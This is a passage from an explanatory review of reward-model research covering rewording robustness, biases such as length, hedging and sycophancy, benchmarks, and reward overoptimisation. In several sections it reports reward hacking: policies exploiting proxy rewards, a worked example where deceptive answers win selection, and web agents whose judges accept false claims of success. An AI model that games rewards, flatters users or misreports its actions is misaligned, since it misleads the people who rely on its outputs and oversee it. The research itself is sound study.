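| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

Regularisation roughly halved the drop in accuracy in the two chat categories and reduced it by a quarter in Reasoning. It also lowered accuracy on the original benchmark by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The regularised model was still more accurate on altered inputs in three categories, but in Safety it did worse on both original and altered inputs. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because HelpSteer2 has no dedicated safety examples. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary rated examples, without the regularisation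 term, improved robustness less.

Training on paraphrases hardly helped with paraphrases in the two hardest categories. The drop they caused fell only from 6.6 to 6.4 points in Chat Hard and rose from 4.9 to 5.5 in Reasoning, so the improvement in these categories came from the other changes. The penalty may have made the scores less sensitive to small differences in general, which would also explain the loss of ordinary accuracy.

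### What annotators like and what models add

A reward model's bias may come from the annotators' taste or from the way the model generalises. To separate the two, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs of answers. They compared the majority choice with those of four reward models trained on Skywork data and three LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

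The reward models' preference for lists seems to reflect the annotators' own taste. The models chose the list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. But when only one answer in the training data contained jargon, annotators chose it just 54.4% of the time, and people liked jargon less when researchers isolated its effect. Yet the reward models contradicted the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs, and they did equally badly on vague answers.

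Across the five features, the average correlation with the exaggerated feature was 0.36 for the reward models' choices and −0.12 for people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's, but that ratio ignores the difference in sign. Individual human choices also vary at random, which weakens their correlations, while a reward model always gives the same answer. The difference in sign is stronger evidence because it means the models on average favoured what people slightly disliked.

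### Length

In the same study, the models chose the padded answer 60.1% of the time. However, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that several newer reward models favor shorter answers. It used school mathematics problems to compare a wrong answer with two versions of a correct one, averaging 171 and 477 words. A model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often in both versions.

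An older reward model, built on the small language model DeBERTa, could not distinguish correct from incorrect math answers of similar length, but usually ranked the correct answer higher when it was long. It apparently relied on length rather than mathematical correctness. Several of the newer models ranked the correct answer first less often when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, so this reversed bias probably comes from that correction rather than from annotators.

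Developers can miss an overcorrection if they measure length bias across prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts, the correction cut the average correlation between score and length, ignoring sign, from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models all ended up favouring shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was further from zero than before. A correlation across prompts partly reflects differences in the prompts' baseline scores, which are arbitrary and don't affect which answer wins.

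### Confident tone

Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five reward models tended to score wrong answers higher without the hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A correct answer may deserve a higher score without the hedge, but it should score higher than a wrong answer either way.

Annotators may not be responsible for this bias against hedging. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which LLM judges penalised expressions of uncertainty but people did not. A reward model could still learn the penalty from annotators who are indifferent to tone, if the answers they reject as wrong are hedged more often than the ones they accept. This evidence is thin, since Lee and colleagues studied LLM judges rather than reward models and the hedging experiment had no human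 comparison.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts, is harder to trace. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people and reward models each chose the flattering answer about half the time, while LLM judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time. But the reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of the individual pairs, compared with the 50% expected from two independent coin tosses. The models had roughly learned how often people choose flattery, but were poor at predicting which flattering answers people would choose.

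Agreeing with a false claim is a more serious fault than flattery. Fein and colleagues took questions where a reward model had ranked the correct answer first, then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
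| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Most of the newer models did much better than the old one, but even the best followed a wrong suggestion about a quarter of the time. Sycophancy does not explain all of this. The DeBERTa model ranked every right answer first when the user made no suggestion, but only 60% of them when the user suggested the right answer, so the extra text itself must have disturbed its scores. People were not asked to judge the same answers, so the experiment cannot show how much of the bias comes from annotators.

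Some biases are also easier to remove than others. Fein and colleagues took the difference between a reward model's average internal representations of hedged and direct answers as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed this direction from every answer's representation before the final layer computed the score. This reduced the penalty for hedging, and the same method reduced length bias. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, fell by less than one point on average. The method failed for sycophancy. Users are often right, so agreement is partly a sign of a good answer, and reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems.

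### Crome: teaching the difference with synthetic pairs

These corrections require developers to know which surface feature to remove. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, propose a method called Crome that does not. A language model first lists the qualities that should matter for a given question, such as accuracy or relevance. It then helps to create two kinds of training pairs:

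- For a causal pair, the language model rewrites an answer to make one quality better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the preference label.
- For a neutral pair, the researchers attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answers the question, so differences in length or polish should not affect the score.

The loss for a neutral pair is the same as for a soft label of 50%, so it pulls the two scores together.

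Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons involving answers to other prompts. The original reWordBench was not public, so they rebuilt it with 23 changes, and their scores are not directly comparable with those above. The table shows results for a 9-billion-parameter model that reads both answers together. An open model, Gemma 3 27B, generated the synthetic answers.

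| Training | RewardBench | Rebuilt reWordBench | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.8 |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 |

Crome beat RRM by 3.2 points on the altered inputs, but it was already 2.6 points ahead on the original ones. Most of its advantage therefore comes from better accuracy in general rather than greater resistance to surface changes. Crome's accuracy still fell by about 17 points on the altered inputs.

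When Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the synthetic answers, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench grew to 5.3 points, mostly from the safety and reasoning categories. Crome did slightly worse than RRM on ordinary chat for some models, and up to 3.3 points worse on Chat Hard. When each reward model picked the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 22%, with ties in the rest.

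The method also depends on how the language model judges quality. If that model treats honest expressions of uncertainty as flaws, as LLM judges often seem to, Crome would train the reward model to penalise them.

### Robustness tests in 2026

The weakness persists in 2026, although some biases have become smaller or changed direction. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested 11 generative and 7 scoring models for 12 biases, including false citations, emotional tone and claims that most people prefer one answer. They counted a bias only when it overturned a correct judgment, so that errors a model would have made anyway did not count as bias. Both kinds showed significant biases, but the biases varied greatly between models.

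*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers from a public chatbot comparison site. In each pair, people had preferred the answer with the less appealing style. The models agreed with people on only 33% of these pairs on average. That figure overstates how often the models err in everyday use, because the researchers chose pairs on which a bias towards style would give the wrong answer. On a second test, where style conflicts with quality, average accuracy was 53%. The paper's method adjusts the weights of the final layer to reduce the influence of whichever features most affect the scores in a new dataset. It raised the two averages to 51% and 61%, so even the corrected models did little better than chance on the first test.

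Correcting one bias can also strengthen another, because surface features are correlated. Lamparth and colleagues found that after they added a length penalty to the reward, the trained policy gave shorter answers but sounded more confident and got fewer factual questions right. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved to another feature.

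Rewording also affects models that judge video. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and decide whether it has followed an instruction. In one setting, rewording the instruction switched the verdict of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout between success and failure on more than half of the recordings. Two dedicated reward models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were much more consistent than the general-purpose models. Greater size alone did not solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout both date from 2025, so newer LLM judges may be more consistent.

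## Does a more accurate reward model train a better system?

A more accurate reward model trains a better system only up to a point. More accurate models are generally better at picking the best of several answers. In reinforcement learning, a very inaccurate model does harm, but above a moderate level of accuracy, further gains often make no difference to the trained policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them and on how well the reward model suits the policy being trained.

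### How benchmarks measure accuracy

Most benchmarks measure a reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) instead puts one right answer among three wrong ones and measures how often the model scores the right one highest, which reduces the accuracy of guessing to 25%.

Scores from the two formats aren't comparable. Suppose a reward model scores the right answer above any given wrong one with probability p. If the Bradley-Terry formula is extended to four answers in the standard way, the model picks the right one out of four with probability

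p / (p + 3(1 − p)).

| Accuracy on pairs | Expected accuracy with four answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 44% |
| 80% | 57% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 95% | 86% |

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs. By this formula, a model with 90% accuracy on pairs would lose 15 points from the format change alone, so harder questions may explain only a small part of the drop.

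A benchmark also needs a way to determine which answer is right. If it relies on people's preferences, labeling errors limit the accuracy even a perfect model can reach. RewardBench 2 mostly avoids this problem by using answers that the researchers could check for correctness.

### The six domains of RewardBench 2

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished requests from real users. The last column of the table gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average (84.1) in the results published with the benchmark. Newer models may do better.

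| Domain | Prompts | How the right answer differs from the wrong ones | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the correct result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that the others fulfil | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | It addresses the question asked, not a similar one | 98.4 |
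| Ties | 102 | Several answers are right | 81.2 |

Precise instructions were the hardest domain for most models. The other leading models scored between 35 and 62. With only 160 prompts, a score of 66 has a margin of error of about 7 points, so small differences in this domain mean little. The weakness also matters less because a program can check most of these constraints, so developers can use a verifiable reward for them. General-purpose LLM judges were also competitive. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5, and its 89.8 in mathematics beat the top reward model.

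Some of the labels still depend on language models. In the factuality domain, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both judged the answers, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. An answer would be labelled correct if both models missed its error. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from the language model they were built on, so most domains mix answers from many models.

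The ties domain tests the size of score gaps as well as their order. One prompt, which has seven right answers, asks for a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3 points, "green" 1 and "brown" 0.5. Both right answers score higher than the wrong one, but the gap between "red" and "green" is four times the gap between "green" and "brown". Training on these scores would do more to make the policy answer "red" every time than to stop it from answering "brown". To do well in this domain, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one by more than the spread among the right answers.

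### Picking the best of 16 answers

Malik and colleagues first tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well 113 reward models perform in best-of-N selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, generated 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Each reward model then selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the answers they selected was 0.87. Scores in the benchmark's factuality domain were the most predictive.

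This correlation is strong, but the 113 models covered a wide range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation and makes it less informative about a choice between two good models. The researchers also deliberately chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger ones got most of the 16 answers right. That left fewer wrong answers for the reward models to screen out and made the results less informative.

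Pairwise accuracy can also miss the errors that matter most for best-of-N, because it gives every pair equal weight. A reward model that ranks the worst of 16 answers first and orders the other 15 perfectly gets 105 of the 120 pairs right, an accuracy of 87.5%, yet it always picks the worst answer. The four-answer format is closer to practical use, since the right answer has to score higher than the other three.

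### Training with 17 reward models

In the second experiment, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They tested the resulting policies on nine tasks, on which the starting policy averaged 54.1. The best-of-16 results in the table come from a different set of tasks, so the last two columns can't be compared directly.

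| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

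The benchmark identified the very bad reward models, one of which cut the policy's average to 38.0. But the first nine models had benchmark scores spanning nearly 19 points and produced almost equally good policies. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5.

The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy through reinforcement learning. Llama Instruct and Tulu share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but differ in lineage, meaning the further training that Meta gave the first and the Allen Institute gave the second. Training the reward model and the policy on different prompts also reduced the gains, though by less.

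Malik and colleagues confirmed the effect of lineage with a weaker KL penalty but didn't establish its cause. They used one starting policy and only three reward models from the other lineage. They also report only the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides any later decline in quality. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own policy, instead of using the published model.

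### When the older benchmark pointed the wrong way

An earlier experiment measured the results of training by asking real users. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. It combines 16,038 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous chatbots, with 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check.

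Researchers took nine popular reward models with high scores on the original RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. For each prompt, the top-ranked answer was paired as the preferred one with a rejected answer from a randomly chosen rank. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train nine copies of Llama, one on each reward model's pairs, and put them on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

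The best copy reached an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained model, so users would prefer the copy about 55% of the time. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the untrained model, though within the margin of error. One of these four had learned from Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the reward models.

Accuracy on individual human preferences was the best predictor of these results, while how well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots overall barely predicted them. Frick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between the new benchmark and the Arena scores, which rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. With only nine reward models, however, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value between about 0.2 and 0.95.

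Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena results, so choosing the model with the higher score tended to produce a worse chatbot. The benchmark may still have measured the right thing at first. Among the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, scores on the old and new versions correlated at 0.97. The two versions agreed less well on other developers' models, possibly, they suggest, because those developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark. Frick and colleagues chose only models near the top of the old benchmark's rankings, where such tuning would matter most and real differences would be small.

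### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain how a reward model can rank answers perfectly and still be nearly useless for training. Policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes PPO, make an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's current average and less likely if it scores below. In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number per answer, the push on that number is

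(probability of the answer) × (its score − the average score).

If the policy's likely answers all have nearly equal scores, each training update changes the policy very little. In the following example, a policy gives each of four answers 25% of the time. A flat reward model ranks the answers correctly but gives them almost equal scores. A steep one swaps A with B and C with D, but scores the good pair well above the bad pair.

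| Answer | True quality | Flat model's score | Push | Steep model's score | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.52 | +0.005 | 0.7 | +0.05 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.51 | +0.0025 | 0.9 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.49 | −0.0025 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.48 | −0.005 | 0.3 | −0.05 |

The flat model orders all six pairs correctly, and the steep model orders only four correctly. But the average quality of the policy's answers at first rises about 13 times as fast with the steep model. With unlimited training and no KL penalty, the flat model would eventually produce the better policy, because it leads the policy to A while the steep model leads it to B. With a KL penalty (β = 0.1), the flat model never catches up. The best policy under that penalty has an average quality of 0.55 with the flat model and 0.65 with the steep one.

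Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance, the average squared difference between an answer's score and the policy's average score. The variance is 0.00025 for the flat model and 0.1 for the steep one. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum tenfold. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, and fast with one that gets almost every pair wrong but scores a single very good answer far above the rest.

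Multiplying the flat model's scores by 20 would solve the problem in this example. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even then, the variance depends on which answers the policy tends to give:

| Answer | Score | Weak policy's probability | Strong policy's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.95 | 10% | 50% |
| Good | 0.90 | 20% | 50% |
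| Poor | 0.30 | 30% | 0% |
| Nonsense | 0.10 | 40% | 0% |
| **Reward variance** | | 0.12 | 0.0006 |

The reward model ranks outputs perfectly for both policies, but it gives a strong signal only to the weak one. A reward model can therefore become less useful as the policy improves, even if its accuracy stays the same.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each of six reward models. Another reward model stood in for people and supplied the gold reward. Five of the six had learned from different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. The researchers made the sixth by compressing the gold scores without changing their order, so its accuracy was 100%. Training with it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of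 the imperfect models even worked better than training on the gold reward directly.

After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of the two. The negative correlation comes from only six reward models, one of which the researchers had designed to be accurate and slow, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. The researchers note that the relationship changes with the choice of models.

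In their accuracy measurements, the reward model trained only on other models' answers was right on 76.2% of pairs of such answers but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. The reward model trained only on the policy's answers was right on 63.0% and 66.0%, respectively. A public benchmark made up of other models' answers would rank the first reward model higher, although the second is the better choice for training this policy.

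High reward variance isn't enough on its own either. In another test of four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it raised its own score the most but didn't lead to a higher gold reward. Which of the four models worked best also depended on the starting policy. Reward variance may explain the drop that Malik and colleagues found with reward models from another lineage, but they didn't measure it. Best-of-N avoids the problem because a perfectly accurate model always picks the best of the sampled answers.

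### Judging what AI agents did

An AI agent that operates a web browser or a computer produces a trajectory, a record of its actions, such as clicks and typing, and of what appeared on the screen. An evaluator decides whether the whole trajectory achieved the user's goal. Most of these evaluators are LLM judges rather than trained reward models.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 LLM judges with six experts who had labelled 1,302 trajectories from web agents. None of the judges had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the trajectories each one called successful were failures. The best judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and recognised 83.1% of the real successes. Hand-written rules, the official scoring method for most of these tasks, were more precise (83.8%) but recognised only 55.9% of the successes. One rule rejected a correct answer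 because the agent had written a full sentence instead of just "Acadia National Park".

The judges often accepted the agent's account of what it had done. One agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only added it to the basket, and the judge reported a purchase. Such errors can change which agent looks best. On a sample of about 80 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark for web agents, the experts found that an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded more often than one based on Qwen2.5-VL (42.3% against 33.3%). The GPT-4o judge and the rules both put the Qwen agent ahead, by two or three tasks.

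Precision also depends on how often agents succeed. Suppose a judge correctly labels 83% of successes but mislabels 15% of failures as successes. If agents succeed 30% of the time, its precision is 70%. If they succeed 5% of the time, its precision falls to 23%, because there are more failures to mislabel and fewer successes to find. A judge that looks adequate on easy tasks may therefore be unreliable on hard ones, where developers most need to identify the few successes.

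The judges in that test date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are less likely to report success when the agent has failed. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which writes a rubric from the task alone, finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion, and gives them precedence over the agent's claims. The researchers tested it on 140 trajectories labelled by in-house experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators. Each cell in the table below gives the in-house result first.

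| Evaluator | Failures called successes | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The outside annotators' labels are the fairer test of the verifier, because the researchers had developed it on the in-house set. Its agreement with these annotators (a kappa of 0.58) was about as high as their agreement with one another (0.53 to 0.57). Even so, the reported rates imply that only about 17 of the 106 trajectories were successes, and that the verifier's precision was about 62%. When most trajectories fail, even an 8% error rate on failures makes a large share of the predicted successes wrong.

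The labels are also open to dispute. After reading the verifier's reasoning, the outside annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed real mistakes or deferred to the verifier. Rosset and colleagues also applied their own guidelines to 30 trajectories that AgentRewardBench's experts had labeled successful, and rejected eight.

A single verdict on the whole trajectory gives no credit for partial progress, so an agent that fails at the ninth subgoal gets the same zero as one that fails at the first (*OSWorld-Pro*, 2026). *OSWorld-Pro* therefore provides more than 67,000 human judgments of individual steps. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) uses step-level scores to train an agent and tests those scores on two sets of labelled steps.

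One of these sets, *CUARewardBench* (2025), covers desktop software and has human labels for 272 trajectories and 346 steps. Its most reliable evaluator requires the same verdict from several prompts, which presumably leaves some cases undecided. Its precision was 89.8% for whole trajectories and 81.7% for steps. About half the trajectories were successes, which makes high precision easier to reach than in a set where most fail. The steps were a harder test because the annotators had looked for good actions that weren't obvious and bad ones that seemed reasonable.

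## Why does optimising hard against a reward model fail?

Optimising hard against a reward model fails because a search for high scores also finds the answers that the reward model overrates. At first the search mostly finds better answers, but as it continues, the policy moves towards outputs unlike those that annotators compared. The reward model's errors are larger on these outputs, and its training data can't correct them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

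### Selecting for overestimates

Suppose each score is an answer's true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a developer draws 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will average 2.5, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. A randomly chosen answer would have an average error of zero, but the winner's is positive because a large positive error helps an answer win.

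With this kind of error, quality still rises with the score, but only half as fast. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average score of 4.6 and an average quality of 2.3. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that if quality has variance V and the error has variance E, the expected quality is the score multiplied by V / (V + E), with both measured from their averages. This kind of error therefore cannot explain why the gold reward eventually falls.

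Optimising harder lowers quality only if the reward model's largest errors are on the answers that optimisation favours. Suppose a policy gives an ordinary answer (quality 0) 90% of the time, a good answer (quality 1) 9.9% of the time, and a deceptive answer (quality −2) 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores the first two kinds correctly but gives the deceptive answer 2 points.

| Answers drawn | Chance that the winner is deceptive | Average score | Average quality |
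|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.63 | −0.90 |

Picking the answer that this reward model scores highest out of 1,000 gives a much worse result than drawing a single answer. Yet the model correctly orders about 99% of the pairs whose answers differ in quality, so it would do very well on a benchmark. The problem would also be hard to spot in its training data, because only about two in every 1,000 comparisons would include a deceptive answer.

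Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-N, which only chooses among answers the starting policy already gives. Once training has made the deceptive answer common, the policy can produce variations on it that score even higher. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on comparisons in which the longer answer was always better. Such a model may score length highly without limit, although extra length adds nothing beyond some point. They had seen trained policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

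### Gao and colleagues' curves

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall using their gold model instead of annotators. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against proxies of different sizes, using best-of-N and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They set the starting policy's average score to zero, so any score above zero is a gain.

The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Two formulas describe the gain in gold reward, where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point:

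- Best-of-N: gain = d(a − bd)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b log d)

The coefficient a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly further optimisation erodes the gain. Both coefficients depend on the method and the proxy. The second formula breaks down near d = 0, where it gives an infinite slope.

For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats (units based on natural logarithms). The divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak occurs at about 1,400 samples.

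| Samples per answer | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

In this example, 16 samples already achieve 79% of the greatest possible gain. Past the peak, the gain declines slowly, and the developer would need about 200 billion samples to lose all of it. Best-of-N is hard to overdo because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Reinforcement learning does not slow the divergence in this way. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

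"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger proxies reached higher peaks in gold reward. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly changed with the size of the proxy, and nearly all the improvement came from a smaller b. More data also helped, but proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not.

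Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same gain, so a safe KL limit for one method may not be safe for the other. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at the same proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in gold reward.

A larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster. The gold reward rose less with a 6-billion-parameter policy than with the 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it started higher, but it peaked at nearly the same divergence. The researchers tried only these two sizes, and they warn that the curves may not hold for systems capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

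The gold model also made mistakes. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy chose the correct answer, "A sponge", from ten samples, and the gold model scored it 0.48. The proxy's choice from 100 samples was a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. Its choice from 30,000 was a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer, so going from 100 to 30,000 samples counted as an improvement in the experiment.

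### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, proposes one. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

The theory imagines a large collection of possible answers. Their qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The policy's average quality can then exceed the starting policy's by at most

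σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

The proof has two parts, one for each limit:

- **Divergence.** A policy that chooses without any information about quality gets answers whose qualities follow the original normal distribution. Raising the average of that distribution by an amount Δ requires a divergence of at least Δ²/2σ². A budget of K therefore allows a gain of at most σ√(2K).
- **Data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Because the qualities are independent, the comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gives only average quality. The policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM answers, and the best of m normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log m).

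For example, let σ be 1 and p be 1%. With 100,000 comparisons, about 2,000 of the compared answers suit each prompt, and the gain cannot exceed 3.90. Reaching this limit would take a divergence of at least 7.6 nats, the same as from choosing the best of about 5,400 answers. With a million comparisons, the limit rises only to 4.45.

The paper also shows that a policy can come close to the bound. If the comparisons cover every pair within a small set of answers, they give the full ranking of that set, and the policy can pick the best answer that suits the prompt. With large budgets, the policy achieves at least about 70% of the maximum. The practical advice is to let K grow with log M, since a smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused and a larger one adds risk without raising the limit.

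The bound explains why the gain must stop growing, but not why it falls. An ideal proxy in this model would score every answer at its expected quality given the data, so an answer that nobody had compared would get an average score, and the policy would not learn to favour it. Optimising further against such a proxy would never do harm. But real networks give high scores to unfamiliar answers, and the theory does not cover these errors.

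To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model to label pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward its selections reached at any number of answers per prompt.

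With the smallest proxy, which had 0.6 billion parameters, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks across ten training-set sizes, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. These fits rule out rapid growth but are weaker evidence for the exact formula, because a line in log M explained 99.0%, and log M and √(log M) have almost the same shape over this range. Tests with the larger proxies favoured √(log M) more clearly when the labels had no noise.

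In either case, the returns on data diminish quickly. A hundredfold increase in comparisons, from 3,000 to 300,000, raises √(log M) from 2.83 to 3.55, or about 25%. The gain itself may change by a different percentage, because the fitted line includes a constant, but the improvement is still modest.

Label noise did not change this pattern. The researchers drew new labels at random using the Bradley-Terry formula, which made errors most common when two answers had similar gold scores. This changed 33.6% of the labels, but the formula for the curve still explained 95.1% of the variation for the smallest proxy. A close fit to the curve's shape does not rule out a lower curve, because the theory allows noise to reduce the gain at every amount of data. The simulated errors also had no consistent direction, unlike errors caused by a human preference for long answers.

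The experiment is also limited because it used no human labels and the researchers did not train a policy. They tested best-of-N and a method that approximates reinforcement learning by giving high-scoring answers more weight. Both methods used the same 8,192 answers, so neither could produce the unfamiliar outputs that training can.

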